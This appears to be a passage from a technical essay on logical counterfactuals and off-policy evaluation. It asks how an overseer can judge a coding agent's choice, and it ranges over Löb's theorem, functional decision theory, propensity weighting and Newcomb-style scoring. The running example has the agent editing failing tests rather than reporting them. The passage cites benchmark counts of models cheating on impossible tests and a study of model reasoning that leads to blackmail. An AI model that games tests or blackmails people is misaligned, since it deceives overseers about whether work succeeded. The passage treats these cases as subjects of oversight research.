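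Suppose PA proved P. The agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because its premise would be false. So a proof of P would make P true, and PA can verify this reasoning. Löb's theorem says that whenever PA proves that a proof of P would make P true, PA proves P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable",

□(□P → P) → □P.

So PA proves P, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5. An overseer who examines this agent can prove both that it would have gotten 10 by taking the $10 and that it would have gotten 0.

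*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies a fix that Vladimir Nesov proposed. The agent first checks whether PA proves that the agent will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action immediately. As long as PA proves no falsehoods, the agent never finds such a proof, so explosion cannot mislead it. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". For a class of simple agents, Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent is guaranteed to take the best action only if it plays chicken or starts its search for each action at the best possible outcome, which has the same effect. He finds the rule unappealing because the agent sabotages its self-knowledge, and he is not sure that an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule.

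The fix has to be in the agent's code, so it is of little use to an overseer. A program that always returns Low will keep returning Low whatever the overseer proves about it.

### Fallenstein's definition

Benja Fallenstein's proposal in *Third-person counterfactuals* at least lets an overseer notice when it has no basis for a comparison. Let Aᵢ mean that the agent takes action i, and Uⱼ that outcome j occurs. Action i leads to outcome j if

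PA ⊢ Aᵢ → Uⱼ and PA ⊬ ¬Aᵢ.

In words, PA proves that the action implies the outcome but does not prove that the agent won't take the action. The added condition blocks the six-line argument about Med, which depended on a proof that the agent won't take the action.

An overseer who asks about an action can now get three verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | The action leads to exactly one outcome | For the agent that searches for proofs in PA, Med leads to 2 |
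| Not enough counterfactuals | PA proves that the agent does not take the action | High and Med, for the program that always returns Low |
| Ambiguous counterfactuals | PA leaves the action open but does not settle its outcome | An action that pays well only if PA is consistent |

If the overseer uses ZFC instead of PA, it no longer gives the PA-based agent bad advice about Med. It reports that it doesn't have enough counterfactuals, which is an improvement, but it can't judge whether the agent made a mistake. Adding axioms never makes an excluded action possible again and may exclude more actions, so an overseer that can prove more will fail to reach a judgment more often.

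Fallenstein can prove that an agent chose well in cases where the definition does give answers. An agent and its environment are fully informative if every available action leads to some outcome, and the agent's choice is optimal if no other action leads to a better one. In a fully informative case, an agent that searches for proofs from the best outcome down always chooses optimally. It cannot find a proof that some action leads to a better outcome than the best available one, since that action would then be the best, and its search will eventually reach the proof for the best action. Fallenstein extends the result to cases where some action provably leads to the best outcome of all, and calls it "rather trivial".

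The definition can also be fairer than a comparison with other programs. Fallenstein describes "evil" problems, which punish an agent for doing the same as some fixed program and reward it for doing anything else. If the fixed program is a copy of the agent, the agent always loses, while a simple program that acts differently wins. The agent could not have won by acting differently, because its copy would have done the same. Fallenstein's definition therefore supports the verdict that the agent did not do badly, whereas an overseer who compares programs would say that it did.

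As Fallenstein concedes, the definition can also give a definite but wrong answer. Suppose an agent can take Safe, which always yields 2, or Bold, which yields 3 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it yields 1. Since PA proves no falsehoods, any agent that takes Bold gets 3. But the agent that searches for proofs takes Safe, and this is the right choice by Fallenstein's definition, under which Bold "leads to" 1.

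The problem comes from the worlds that the definition uses, which are models of PA. A model is any structure that satisfies the axioms. PA proves that Bold implies a payoff of 1 if the payoff is 1 in every model in which the agent takes Bold. Some models contain the ordinary whole numbers plus extra elements that behave like numbers, and some of these elements can meet PA's definition of a proof even though no actual proof exists. This agent would take Bold only after finding a proof that Bold pays 3 or 2. Fallenstein uses Löb's theorem to show that in any model with such a proof, PA also "proves" that the agent does not take Bold. Bold therefore pays 1 in all of those models.

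The case is fully informative, so the overseer gets no warning. It certifies Safe as optimal, although the agent could have had 3 by taking Bold. An agent that uses a stronger theory than PA would escape this problem, but one can build a matching problem for that theory too.

### Cutting the agent out

An overseer can evaluate what-ifs more easily than an agent can. *Embedded Agency* suggests that correct what-ifs look easy from the outside because whoever sets up a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a gap where the agent goes. The overseer can do the same. It can remove A() from the environment, put High in the gap and calculate a payoff of 3, without supposing that the program returned something it cannot return.

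This method is probably enough for a coding agent working alone on one project, because the team can look at what happens to the project after a bug report, whichever program wrote it. But the method works just as well on things that make no choices. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. If the environment gives rewards based on the word on the rock, the rock would have done better with "High". The overseer can work out that another action would have earned a higher reward without learning whether the thing it judges could choose.

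The method fails when something else in the environment depends on the agent's program. Soares and Fallenstein use a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An overseer who changes one program's action and holds the other's fixed, with probability p of cooperation, values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1. Defecting always comes out ahead by 1. But the programs are identical, so one cannot defect while the other cooperates, and the real comparison is between 2 and 1. (Many decision theorists defend defection all the same, for the reasons they give for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

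Soares and Fallenstein consider representing this link with an extra node, in a graph like Pearl's, for the algorithm that both programs run. Setting that node to "cooperate" changes both actions at once. Nobody knows how to draw such graphs in general. The overseer would have to recognise the same algorithm in another programming language or in disguised code, and to handle an opponent that copies the agent only 80% of the time. It would also need to know how changing one algorithm affects others that resemble it without referring to it. The overseer's own predictor raises this problem, because if we suppose that the agent had reported the failure, it is unclear whether we should also suppose that the predictor had forecast a report.

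*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, builds a theory of choice on this idea. In this theory, an agent should pick the best output for its decision function to have, taking into account everything that depends on that function. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* explains this dependence as two decision processes involving the same calculation, whether or not either causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfying account of the counterfactuals involved. They regard the difficulty as technical, since people manage with rough heuristics and an agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change.

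*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) is less optimistic. Researchers can test an ordinary causal model by experiment, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could find out what would follow from intervening on a logical fact. An overseer has the same difficulty. It can change the code and run the new version, but this tests a different program and does not show which other programs should have changed along with the first.

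### Supposing the impossible

In the fullest reply since then, *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek points out that "the agent's algorithm" is ambiguous. It can mean the particular function that the agent in fact runs, which could not have had another output, or it can mean whatever function the agent runs, as "the president" can mean whoever holds the office. On the second meaning, "if the agent's algorithm had recommended reporting" describes a possible situation in which the agent runs a different function. Functional decision theory can give the advice its defenders want on this meaning, so most human agents, who do not know their own algorithm, never need to suppose anything impossible.

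Kocurek accepts that the problem remains for artificial agents that know their source code. It also remains for an overseer who knows the agent's code and wants to judge that exact program. The overseer can adopt the looser meaning, but then it compares the agent with a different program, as it does on the policy reading.

Kocurek thinks that even the strict question has answers, because philosophers already have several accounts of counterpossibles. One objection, from Wolfgang Schwarz, is that probabilities can violate the axioms of probability under an impossible supposition. If we suppose that a sentence is both true and false, the sentence and its negation each get probability 1, but the axioms require the two probabilities to add up to 1. Kocurek answers that the theorist uses "not" in the ordinary sense when stating the axioms, while the person who supposes the impossible may be using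 it in another sense. On this approach, supposing something impossible means trying out another interpretation of one's words, and we learn what would follow by exploring interpretations. But someone still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable. Kocurek says that this depends on context and that the problem "lingers".

An old complaint about the standard account is that it makes every what-if with an impossible premise true, including the claim that sick children would have been cured if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) starts from this complaint and separates two kinds of impossibility. Some impossible worlds still obey classical logic, such as one where gold has atomic number 50, so we can reason about them in the usual way and conclude that gold would still be a metal. In "anti-logical" worlds, the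 rules of logic can fail, and a contradiction no longer implies everything.

This logic would stop the overseer from deriving that Med leads to 3, but it may not support the correct claim that High leads to 3. If every world that obeys classical logic must also obey arithmetic, a program that always returns Low can return High only in an anti-logical world. In such a world, the truth of one sentence places no general constraint on the truth of another, so the overseer would need another basis for linking High to 3.

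### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor, who gives the example of a robot that simulates its own source code after acting, argues that a good theory of logical counterfactuals is unlikely because reasoning about an incoherent world must eventually lead to a contradiction. She describes two ways to avoid using logical counterfactuals.

On the view Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can usefully ask what follows from each action. Once it knows, every conditional about an action it does not take is trivially true. Taylor acknowledges that this makes it hard for one agent to judge another, since the two know different things and so accept different conditionals. On this view, an overseer who has already proved what the agent will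 do has no meaningful alternatives to compare with that action. The overseer could still ask whether the agent reasoned well from what it knew at the time.

Taylor prefers the other view, on which an agent's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had taken the other action, it would have had different code and would have found that code when it looked, so there would be no contradiction. But on this view the past would have been different too, because something must have led the programmers to write different code.

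Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, objects that such a past might differ from ours in ways that distort the comparison. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that the left path yields 10 and the right path 5. The most plausible world in which its program takes the right path may be one where that path yields 100, which is irrelevant to the choice the agent actually faces. One commenter suggested changing the code as little as possible, by adding a single exception for this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her view. This approach gives the correct answer for the program that always returns Low, but the overseer is again judging a program that nobody built.

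In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski discusses a more permissive view, in which an agent may hold almost any counterfactual beliefs that meet a few coherence conditions. On this view, it may have been a mistake to look for a correct procedure for forming these beliefs, just as it would have been a mistake to delay probability theory until everyone agreed on the right starting beliefs. One condition is that if B would lead to A, and B happens, then A happens too. An agent can therefore test its beliefs by doing B and seeing whether A follows. An overseer of a fixed program cannot make the program do B, so the overseer cannot test its beliefs about the alternatives in this way.

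Demski thinks this permissive view needs tighter constraints, because a bookmaker can profit from an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. He has not yet constructed the theory he hopes for, in which the two kinds of expectation agree in real situations but may differ inside a hypothetical argument. Such a theory would keep an agent from rejecting a good action because of a spurious proof.

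### Several meanings of "could"

Soares doubts that the question about the program that always returns Low has a single answer. In a comment on his post, he considers a case with a second program, l, whose code is identical to that of the agent's program, A. In one such case, the environment writes 3 in the row for High, then 2 in the row for Med, then 1 in whichever row l returns, replacing anything already there. It then pays the agent the amount in the row that A returns. Both programs return Low, so the agent gets 1. What would it have got if "the program that always returns Low" had returned High?

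| Which program returns High instead | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Only A | 3, because the table is unchanged and A names the top row |
| Only l | Nothing, because A still names Low and that row is now empty |
| Both | 1, because l has replaced the 3 in the row that A names |

Soares says none of these is objectively correct, and the answer depends on what we mean by "could". He applies the same point to the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, where the right action depends on whether we think one program could change without the other.

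If he is right, an overseer who says that the agent should have acted differently has to say what else would have changed. Suppose a company runs the coding agent on a thousand projects, and many of the runs reach the same choice in the same way. "It should have reported the failure" could be about this run alone, in which case reporting would have interrupted one team once. Or it could be about all of those runs, in which case reporting might have flooded the company with reports but would also have let its teams trust a passing test. An overseer reviewing a single incident may want to ask only about that run. If the overseer's score will be used to train the agent, it has reason to ask about all of them, because training changes the weights that all later runs share.

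## Alternatives that almost never happen

Few overseers can prove what an agent will do, but most can use statistics, such as a log of past runs, to estimate how often it takes each action in each kind of situation. An action's propensity is the probability that the agent's policy takes it in a given situation. If an alternative's propensity is small but above zero, the overseer can check how the few runs in which the agent took it went. Those runs were probably unusual in other ways too, and the overseer has to allow for that before using them to judge the rest.

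### Zero and nearly zero

Conditioning on an action means dividing by its probability, so the expected value of an action with probability zero is undefined. The numerator is also zero, and any number fits 0/0 because any number times zero is zero. If the agent was certain not to report the failure, an overseer could value reporting it at 10 or −10 with equal support. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) avoids the problem by requiring every action to have a probability above zero, so its formal version of Newcomb's problem cannot include a perfect predictor.

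No overseer can be sure that the hardware will work, and admitting a little doubt makes the division possible, but the result may be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Given that it took the best action, the agent is probably damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset. The best action therefore gets a lower expected value than the poor one, even though the damage would cause the action rather than result from it.

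Bayes' theorem shows why rare actions are prone to this. For any possible cause C of an action A,

P(C | A) / P(C) = P(A | C) / P(A).

Since P(A | C) is at most 1, observing action A can multiply the probability of a cause C by at most 1/P(A). This limit is 50 for an action the agent takes in 2% of runs, but only about 1.02 for one it takes in 98% of runs, so the overseer learns almost nothing from seeing the common action about which causes were present.

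### A thousand runs of the coding agent

Suppose the overseer has a log of 1,000 runs in which a test failed. In each run, the agent either reported the failure or edited the test, and the bug was either fixable or not.

| Bug | Runs | Reports | Propensity of reporting | Value of a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixable | 50 | 18 | 36% | 10 |
| Fixable | 950 | 2 | 0.21% | 4 |

An overseer who conditions on a report averages over the 20 runs that contain one and gets (18 × 10 + 2 × 4) / 20 = 9.4. An overseer who intervenes supposes that the agent reported in every run, with the same bugs. 5% of those bugs are unfixable, so the value is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.3. The figures differ because conditioning on a report raises the probability of an unfixable bug from 5% to 90%.

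The gap between the two figures can reverse the overseer's judgment of the agent. Suppose the team values every test edit at 5, because some of its tests are out of date and an edit at least lets work continue. The first figure then implies that the agent should have reported far more often, perhaps always, while the second implies that always reporting would be worse than always editing. The best policy is to report unfixable bugs and edit the test for fixable ones, but an overseer can't see this without separate values for the two kinds of bug.

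The overseer can recover 4.3 from the log by inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each report in proportion to how unlikely it was:

value of always reporting = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ / π(Xᵢ).

Here n is the number of runs, the sum covers the runs in which the agent reported, Yᵢ is the value of the report, and π(Xᵢ) is the propensity of reporting a bug of that type. Each of the 18 reports on unfixable bugs has a weight of 50/18 ≈ 2.8, and together they contribute 0.5. Each of the two reports on fixable bugs has a weight of 950/2 = 475, because it represents 475 runs, and together they contribute 2 × 4 × 475 / 1,000 = 3.8.

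So 3.8 of the 4.3 comes from two runs. If one of them had gone badly and been worth 0, the estimate would have dropped by 1.9, while a similar failure in one of the other 18 would have changed it by less than 0.03. The number of runs like those two also varies by chance. With these propensities, about one in seven batches of 1,000 runs would contain no report on a fixable bug, and the formula would then give roughly 0.5.

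Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) argue in *Incremental causal effects* that this instability rightly reflects how much the world the overseer is asking about differs from the one in the log. The overseer could get a more stable estimate by fitting a model to the reports and extrapolating to the other runs, but they warn that this only replaces high variance with high bias.

Propensities this low do occur in practice, though the rare action may be the bad one. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, so any pass is a cheat. On such tasks, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) counted cheats in 5 of 180 runs of Claude Opus 5.5 and 2 of 120 runs of Haiku 5.5. Both 95% intervals run from about 1% or less to about 6%.

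### Learning what settled each choice

The weighting also assumes that, among bugs of the same type, whatever led the agent to report was unrelated to how much the report was worth. Statisticians call this unconfoundedness. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which it fails. Some patients who arrive at a hospital with sepsis also have undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay their antibiotics and also make them more likely to die. A study without data on the heart failure will therefore misjudge how much the delay matters.

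Suppose the coding agent reported the two fixable bugs because they threatened to corrupt customers' data. None of the other 948 fixable bugs posed this threat, and reporting one of them would have been worth only 1. The true value of always reporting is then (50 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 948 × 1) / 1,000 ≈ 1.5, so the estimate of 4.3 was almost three times the true value. An overseer who reads more of the agent's internal state might discover the threat to the data and put the other 948 bugs in their own group. That removes the bias, but the agent never reported a bug in this group. The propensity is therefore zero, the weight would be 1/0, and the overseer can't learn from the log that these reports are worth 1.

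Suppose the overseer learns the entire hidden state that determines each choice. Every run then has a propensity of either one or zero. Weighting requires overlap, also called positivity, meaning that every action being compared has a propensity above zero in every situation considered. No situation here meets that requirement. If the overseer applied the formula anyway, to the 20 reports alone, each report would get a weight of 1 and the result would be 188 / 1,000 ≈ 0.19. This calculation assigns a value of zero to a report in any of the other 980 runs.

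D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, describe this tension in general. Researchers often adjust for as many background variables as they can, since each one might be a hidden cause that biases the comparison. But the more variables they include, the better those variables predict the choice, which leaves fewer similar cases with different choices to compare.

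If every propensity lies between η and 1 − η, no predictor can have an accuracy above 1 − η. So if a predictor is right 99% of the time, some propensities must be at most 1% or at least 99%. The overseer could drop the extreme cases and judge only the rest, which statisticians call trimming, but this may leave few cases. The share of cases with propensities between η and 1 − η is at most the error rate of the best possible predictor divided by η. If that predictor is wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of cases have propensities between 10% and 90%. Trimming also changes the question to whether the agent chose well in the cases where its choice was hard to predict.

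Overlap becomes very hard to satisfy when the overseer reads thousands of activations. Suppose the agent reports half the time, all propensities lie between 10% and 90%, and the overseer takes 10,000 independent readings, each with a standard deviation of 1. D'Amour and colleagues' bound then allows the average reading to differ between reporting runs and editing runs by at most about 0.027. Real activations are correlated, which loosens the bound, but a network that represents its decision in many places could easily exceed it.

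But the overseer doesn't have to adjust for everything it knows. D'Amour and colleagues recommend looking for ways to discard information that predicts the choice but has no bearing on the outcome. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, do this for questions such as whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The text of an email determines its tone, so adjusting for the whole text makes every propensity zero or one. Gui and Veitch instead train a language model to predict the outcome under each tone and adjust only for those two predictions. This still accounts for the email's topic, which affects how fast people reply, but not for wording that matters only to the tone.

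An overseer could likewise take the type of bug into account and ignore an activation that only encodes the decision to edit. This wouldn't help with bugs that threaten customers' data, because the threat both determines the agent's choice and changes how valuable a report is. Ignoring the threat would bring the bias back.

*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) takes the weights from an earlier moment, when the choice was less predictable and both actions were still possible. For the coding agent, this could be the start of the run, when the overseer knows the project but not yet the bug. The overseer also needs a model of what reports are worth. The method is unbiased only if that model's errors don't depend on anything that became known after the earlier moment, and the overseer has to show that this condition holds.

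### Making the agent try the alternative

If the log lacks reports, the overseer can create some by making the agent report in, say, a random 1% of runs. The choice of runs doesn't depend on the bug, so the forced reports have an expected value of 4.3. The average of ten forced reports is typically off by about 0.4, compared with about 2.7 for the estimate from the reweighted log. This exploration also keeps the propensity to report at 1% or more in every run, so no weight can exceed 100.

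This works even for an overseer who can read the agent's whole state. If the overseer also saw the random draw in advance, it could predict every report again. But the draw doesn't affect what a report is worth, so the overseer may leave it out.

*Embedded Agency* discusses exploration as a way for an agent to learn about its options, and adds that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. *Embedded Agency* suggests a rule that makes an agent take a different action when it becomes too sure which one it will take.

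Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action routinely. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might fail to predict a theft that came from random exploration, or might excuse it as an anomaly, but would reject an applicant who stole habitually. The random thefts would therefore make a policy of stealing look better than it is. For the coding agent, a team may investigate an isolated report carefully but stop reading reports once they arrive every day.

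Forcing an action on a language model is also difficult. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined models whose written reasoning sometimes leads to blackmail or whistleblowing, and replaced single sentences in that reasoning. Sentences written by the researchers, by another model or by the same model in another context had little effect on the final behaviour, and the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences the model produced when resampled from the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. An overseer who inserts "I will report the failure" may therefore learn little about what would follow a real decision to report. The overseer could instead resample until the agent decides to report by itself, but at a propensity of 2 in 950 that would take 475 attempts on average.

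Some alternatives are too harmful to try at all. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) point out in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* that randomising over every action can be ethically or financially prohibitive when the stakes are high. The remaining methods use only the existing log.

### Comparing borderline cases

A deterministic agent still has borderline cases. Suppose the coding agent reports a bug whenever it estimates the bug's difficulty to be above 0.80. It always reports a bug at 0.81 and never reports one at 0.79. Because the two bugs are nearly the same, the overseer can compare how the two runs turned out.

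In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) develop this idea for policies with many inputs and several actions. They replace the propensity at a point with the average propensity in a small ball around it, and let the ball shrink. Well inside the region where the agent always edits, the average propensity of the alternative is zero. On a smooth boundary it is one half, so both actions have support there. The method requires the ability to simulate the policy, which an overseer with the agent's weights has. It also requires the value of each action to change continuously across the boundary.

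The comparison shows whether the agent put its boundary in the right place. Narita and colleagues used it to ask whether an online marketplace should offer a coupon to somewhat more customers than its deterministic rule selected, and predicted that the extra revenue would exceed the cost. To extend the result to cases far from the boundary, they must assume that one action beats the other by the same amount everywhere. The coding case violates this assumption, since reporting beats editing by 5 for unfixable bugs but is worse by 1 for fixable ones. The borderline cases therefore don't help an overseer who objects to an edit far from the boundary.

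### Making the alternative a little more likely

The overseer can also ask what would happen if the agent reported somewhat more often. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, multiplies the odds of an action by a chosen number δ, so that a propensity π becomes

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π).

With δ = 2, the agent's propensity to report an unfixable bug rises from 36% to about 53%, and its propensity to report a fixable one rises from 0.21% to 0.42%. In the original example, with edits worth 5, this raises the average value per run from 5.09 to 5.13. The agent should report more often, even though always reporting would lower the average to 4.3.

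The estimate is also much steadier. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the weights for this kind of shift, and for δ = 2 none of them can exceed 2. The two reports on fixable bugs, which had weights of 475, now have weights just under 2. The paper also lets δ vary from case to case, so an overseer could look for the best shift, such as raising the odds of a report only when the bug is unfixable.

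Kennedy's method needs no overlap because it leaves a propensity of zero unchanged. For an overseer who knows the hidden state behind every choice, the shifted policy is identical to the actual one, so the method gives no information about alternatives. Kennedy acknowledges that the effects it estimates are more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how results would change if the agent's tendencies changed gradually, but they seldom identify the best action in a given case.

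### Accepting a range

The overseer can keep its original question if it accepts bounds on the answer instead of a single value. Khan and colleagues split the value of a policy into a part they can identify from the log and a part they can't, and then bound the second part. Suppose every report is worth between 0 and 10, and the overseer knows the hidden state behind each choice. The 20 actual reports contribute 0.19 to the value of always reporting. The other 980 runs contribute between 0 and 9.8, so the value must lie between 0.19 and 9.99, a range too wide to be much use.

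A stronger assumption gives a narrower range. Khan and colleagues assume that similar cases have similar values, and a number L limits how fast the value can change from one case to another. Suppose reports on bugs that affect ten files are worth 8 on average, the agent never reports smaller bugs, and L is 0.5 per file. A report on a six-file bug is then worth between 6 and 10. Since an edit is worth 5, the overseer can conclude that the agent should have reported the bug, even though the log contains no reports of such bugs. For a two-file bug the range is 4 to 10, which includes 5, so the overseer can't tell whether reporting or editing was better.

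The overseer can also check how much the verdict depends on L. In this example, the complaint about the six-file bug holds as long as each file changes the value of a report by less than 0.75. The overseer can't confirm that limit from the log for bugs the agent never reports. If the agent had a good reason to treat the two kinds of bug differently, the value of a report may change sharply at the same point where the agent's behaviour changed.

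Bounds can also help an overseer who has not seen every cause of the choice. Namkoong and colleagues assume a limit on how strongly hidden causes influence each decision, and calculate the worst value consistent with the log. They get informative bounds when the hidden causes affect only one decision. When hidden causes can affect every decision, even a small influence on each can produce an error that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A coding agent makes many decisions in a run, and the same hidden state may influence them all, so the overseer would first have to justify assuming that it affects only the choice between reporting and editing.

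## Scoring a choice when the world responds to predictions of it

The estimates from the log depend on a report being worth the same whether or not anyone expected it, which isn't true when people act on forecasts of the agent's behaviour. Suppose the company reads the coding agent's internal activity before each project and gives the agent a large project only if it expects the agent to leave the tests alone. Editing a test saves a little work on any project, but an agent that tends to edit tests will keep getting small ones. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the large project in place of the million dollars. An overseer scoring an edit has to decide whether to compare it with leaving the tests alone on the same small project or on a large one.

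### Scoring the payoff or the action

The agent in Oesterheld's model cares only about its score. In his causal graph, one part of the world's history influences the agent's action, and the action influences a later part. In Newcomb's problem, the earlier part includes the disposition that the predictor detected, so the action is evidence about the opaque box without affecting it. The overseer sees the action a, may observe something about the world, o, and has private information e that bears on the score. Let U stand for how good the resulting world is by the designer's standards. An overseer who uses evidential decision theory gives the score

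E[U | e, a, o],

and one who uses causal decision theory gives the score

E[U | e, do(a), o].

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the agent takes one box. The causal overseer agrees that the agent probably has the million, so its best estimate of the winnings is $900,000. But if it scores choices by such estimates, the agent has a reason to take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. To encourage the agent to take both boxes instead, the overseer has to give a score that differs from its best estimate.

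The agent also needs a decision theory to work out which action will get the higher score. Oesterheld shows whose theory governs the choice when the two differ:

| Agent and overseer | Overseer sees the payoff | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|
| Both causal | Causal | Causal |
| Causal agent, evidential overseer | Causal | Evidential |
| Evidential agent, causal overseer | Evidential | Causal |
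| Both evidential | Evidential | Evidential |

When the overseer sees the payoff, the agent's theory prevails. Take an evidential agent with a causal overseer, and let R be the score. Then

E[R | a] = E[E[U | e, do(a), o] | a] = E[E[U | e, a, o] | a] = E[U | a].

The second step replaces do(a) with a, which makes no difference once the payoff is known from o. The last step uses the law of total expectation, by which the agent's average over everything the overseer might learn equals its present expectation. With a 90% predictor, the agent expects 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 for one box and 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000 for both, so it takes one box even though its overseer disapproves.

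Now suppose the winnings go into an investment that the overseer can't see, so that it has only the action to go on. For the same agent and overseer,

E[R | a] = Σₑ P(e | a) E[U | e, do(a)] = Σₑ P(e) E[U | e, do(a)] = E[U | do(a)].

If the overseer considers the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty, it scores taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000, so the agent takes both. An evidential overseer would score one box at 900,000 and both at 101,000. Even a causal agent would then take one box, because its choice changes its score, though it still believes the choice can't change what is in the box.

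Oesterheld concludes that an overseer who wants its own decision theory to prevail should score the choice before seeing the outcome. The score will then be less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. His model leaves out purely logical links, such as the one between two copies of a program, though he expects the results to extend to them.

### When the overseer reads the policy

The second derivation replaces P(e | a) with P(e), which assumes that the overseer's private information is independent of the action. This assumption is reasonable for the information Oesterheld considers, such as human values that the agent's program cannot represent. It is wrong for an overseer who can predict the agent, because a read-out of the agent's policy is evidence about what the agent will do. Oesterheld does not work out this case, so the calculation below is an original extension of his model.

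Suppose e is a read-out that is equally likely beforehand to be "one box" or "both boxes". Whichever action the agent takes, the read-out matches it 90% of the time. The predictor used the same read-out to decide whether to fill the opaque box, so the overseer knows what is inside. If the read-out was "one box", a causal overseer scores taking one box at 1,000,000 and taking both at 1,001,000. If it was "both boxes", the scores are 0 and 1,000. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, so the agent now faces that problem with its score in place of money.

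An evidential agent therefore expects 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, so it takes one box. When e was independent of the action, the same agent compared 500,000 with 501,000 and took both. The causal overseer has lost control of the choice by learning more about the agent, although it never looked at the payoff. This happens whenever the read-out is more than 50.05% accurate, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

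An evidential overseer also loses control. Once it has the read-out, it learns nothing more about the box from the action, so it gives the same scores as the causal overseer. A causal agent treats the read-out as fixed, compares 500,000 with 501,000, and takes both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains the effect with a graph in which the agent's decision rule has its own node. The rule influences both the decision and the prediction, which is why the decision is normally evidence about the box. Observing the prediction blocks that path. Here the overseer has observed the prediction and the agent has not, so they disagree about what the action reveals.

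The causal overseer can regain control by scoring how much more an action earns than a fixed alternative would, given the same read-out. If the alternative is taking one box, then taking one box scores 0. Taking both scores 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 = 1,000 after one read-out and 1,000 − 0 = 1,000 after the other, so every agent takes both. The read-out cancels because the second box adds the same amount in either case. If an action's advantage depended on the read-out, an evidential agent would still consider what the action reveals about the read-out. An evidential overseer, who wants the agent to take one box, has to score the action without using the read-out.

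The company has the same choice with its coding agent. The edit may well look better if the company compares it with a report on the same project, but it looks worse if the company compares a policy of editing with a policy of reporting, including the projects each policy leads to.

### What learning programs do when the world predicts them

Oesterheld left open which decision theory real learning programs follow. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, what a learner comes to do depends on what the predictor tracks. If the predictor forecasts each choice with 90% accuracy, rounds in which the learner takes one box pay more on average, so it learns to take one box.

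The predictor that Bell and colleagues consider knows only the probabilities in the program's policy. If the program takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box adds 5, so taking one box pays 10p on average and taking both pays 5 + 10p. Taking both is better by 5 at every value of p, and the program moves towards it. But the average reward of the whole policy is

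p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which rises from 5 to 10 as p goes from 0 to 1. The program ends up with half of what it could have had.

Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner that explores enough can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the learner follows it. Some learners never settle. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death goes to whichever city it predicts the traveller will choose. The best policy is to flip a fair coin. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value never chooses each city with equal probability, so it can't settle on that policy.

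Random trials can hide the effect of being predictable, as the security guard example showed. Bell and colleagues describe a similar case in which a driverless car tries careful driving on randomly chosen days and gets good results. Once careful cars become common, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off.

Programs can do better if they evaluate whole policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across the set. The agent finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and earns more than the classical agents they compare it with. This is a proof of concept for small problems in which the situation is the same every round.

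### Regret when the other side responds

Researchers in online learning, who study programs that choose repeatedly and learn as they go, have a similar dispute about how to score them. They use regret, which is how much more a program would have earned with the best fixed alternative. Let xₜ be the choice in round t and uₜ the payoff, which can depend on every choice so far. Standard regret is

max over y of Σₜ [uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)].

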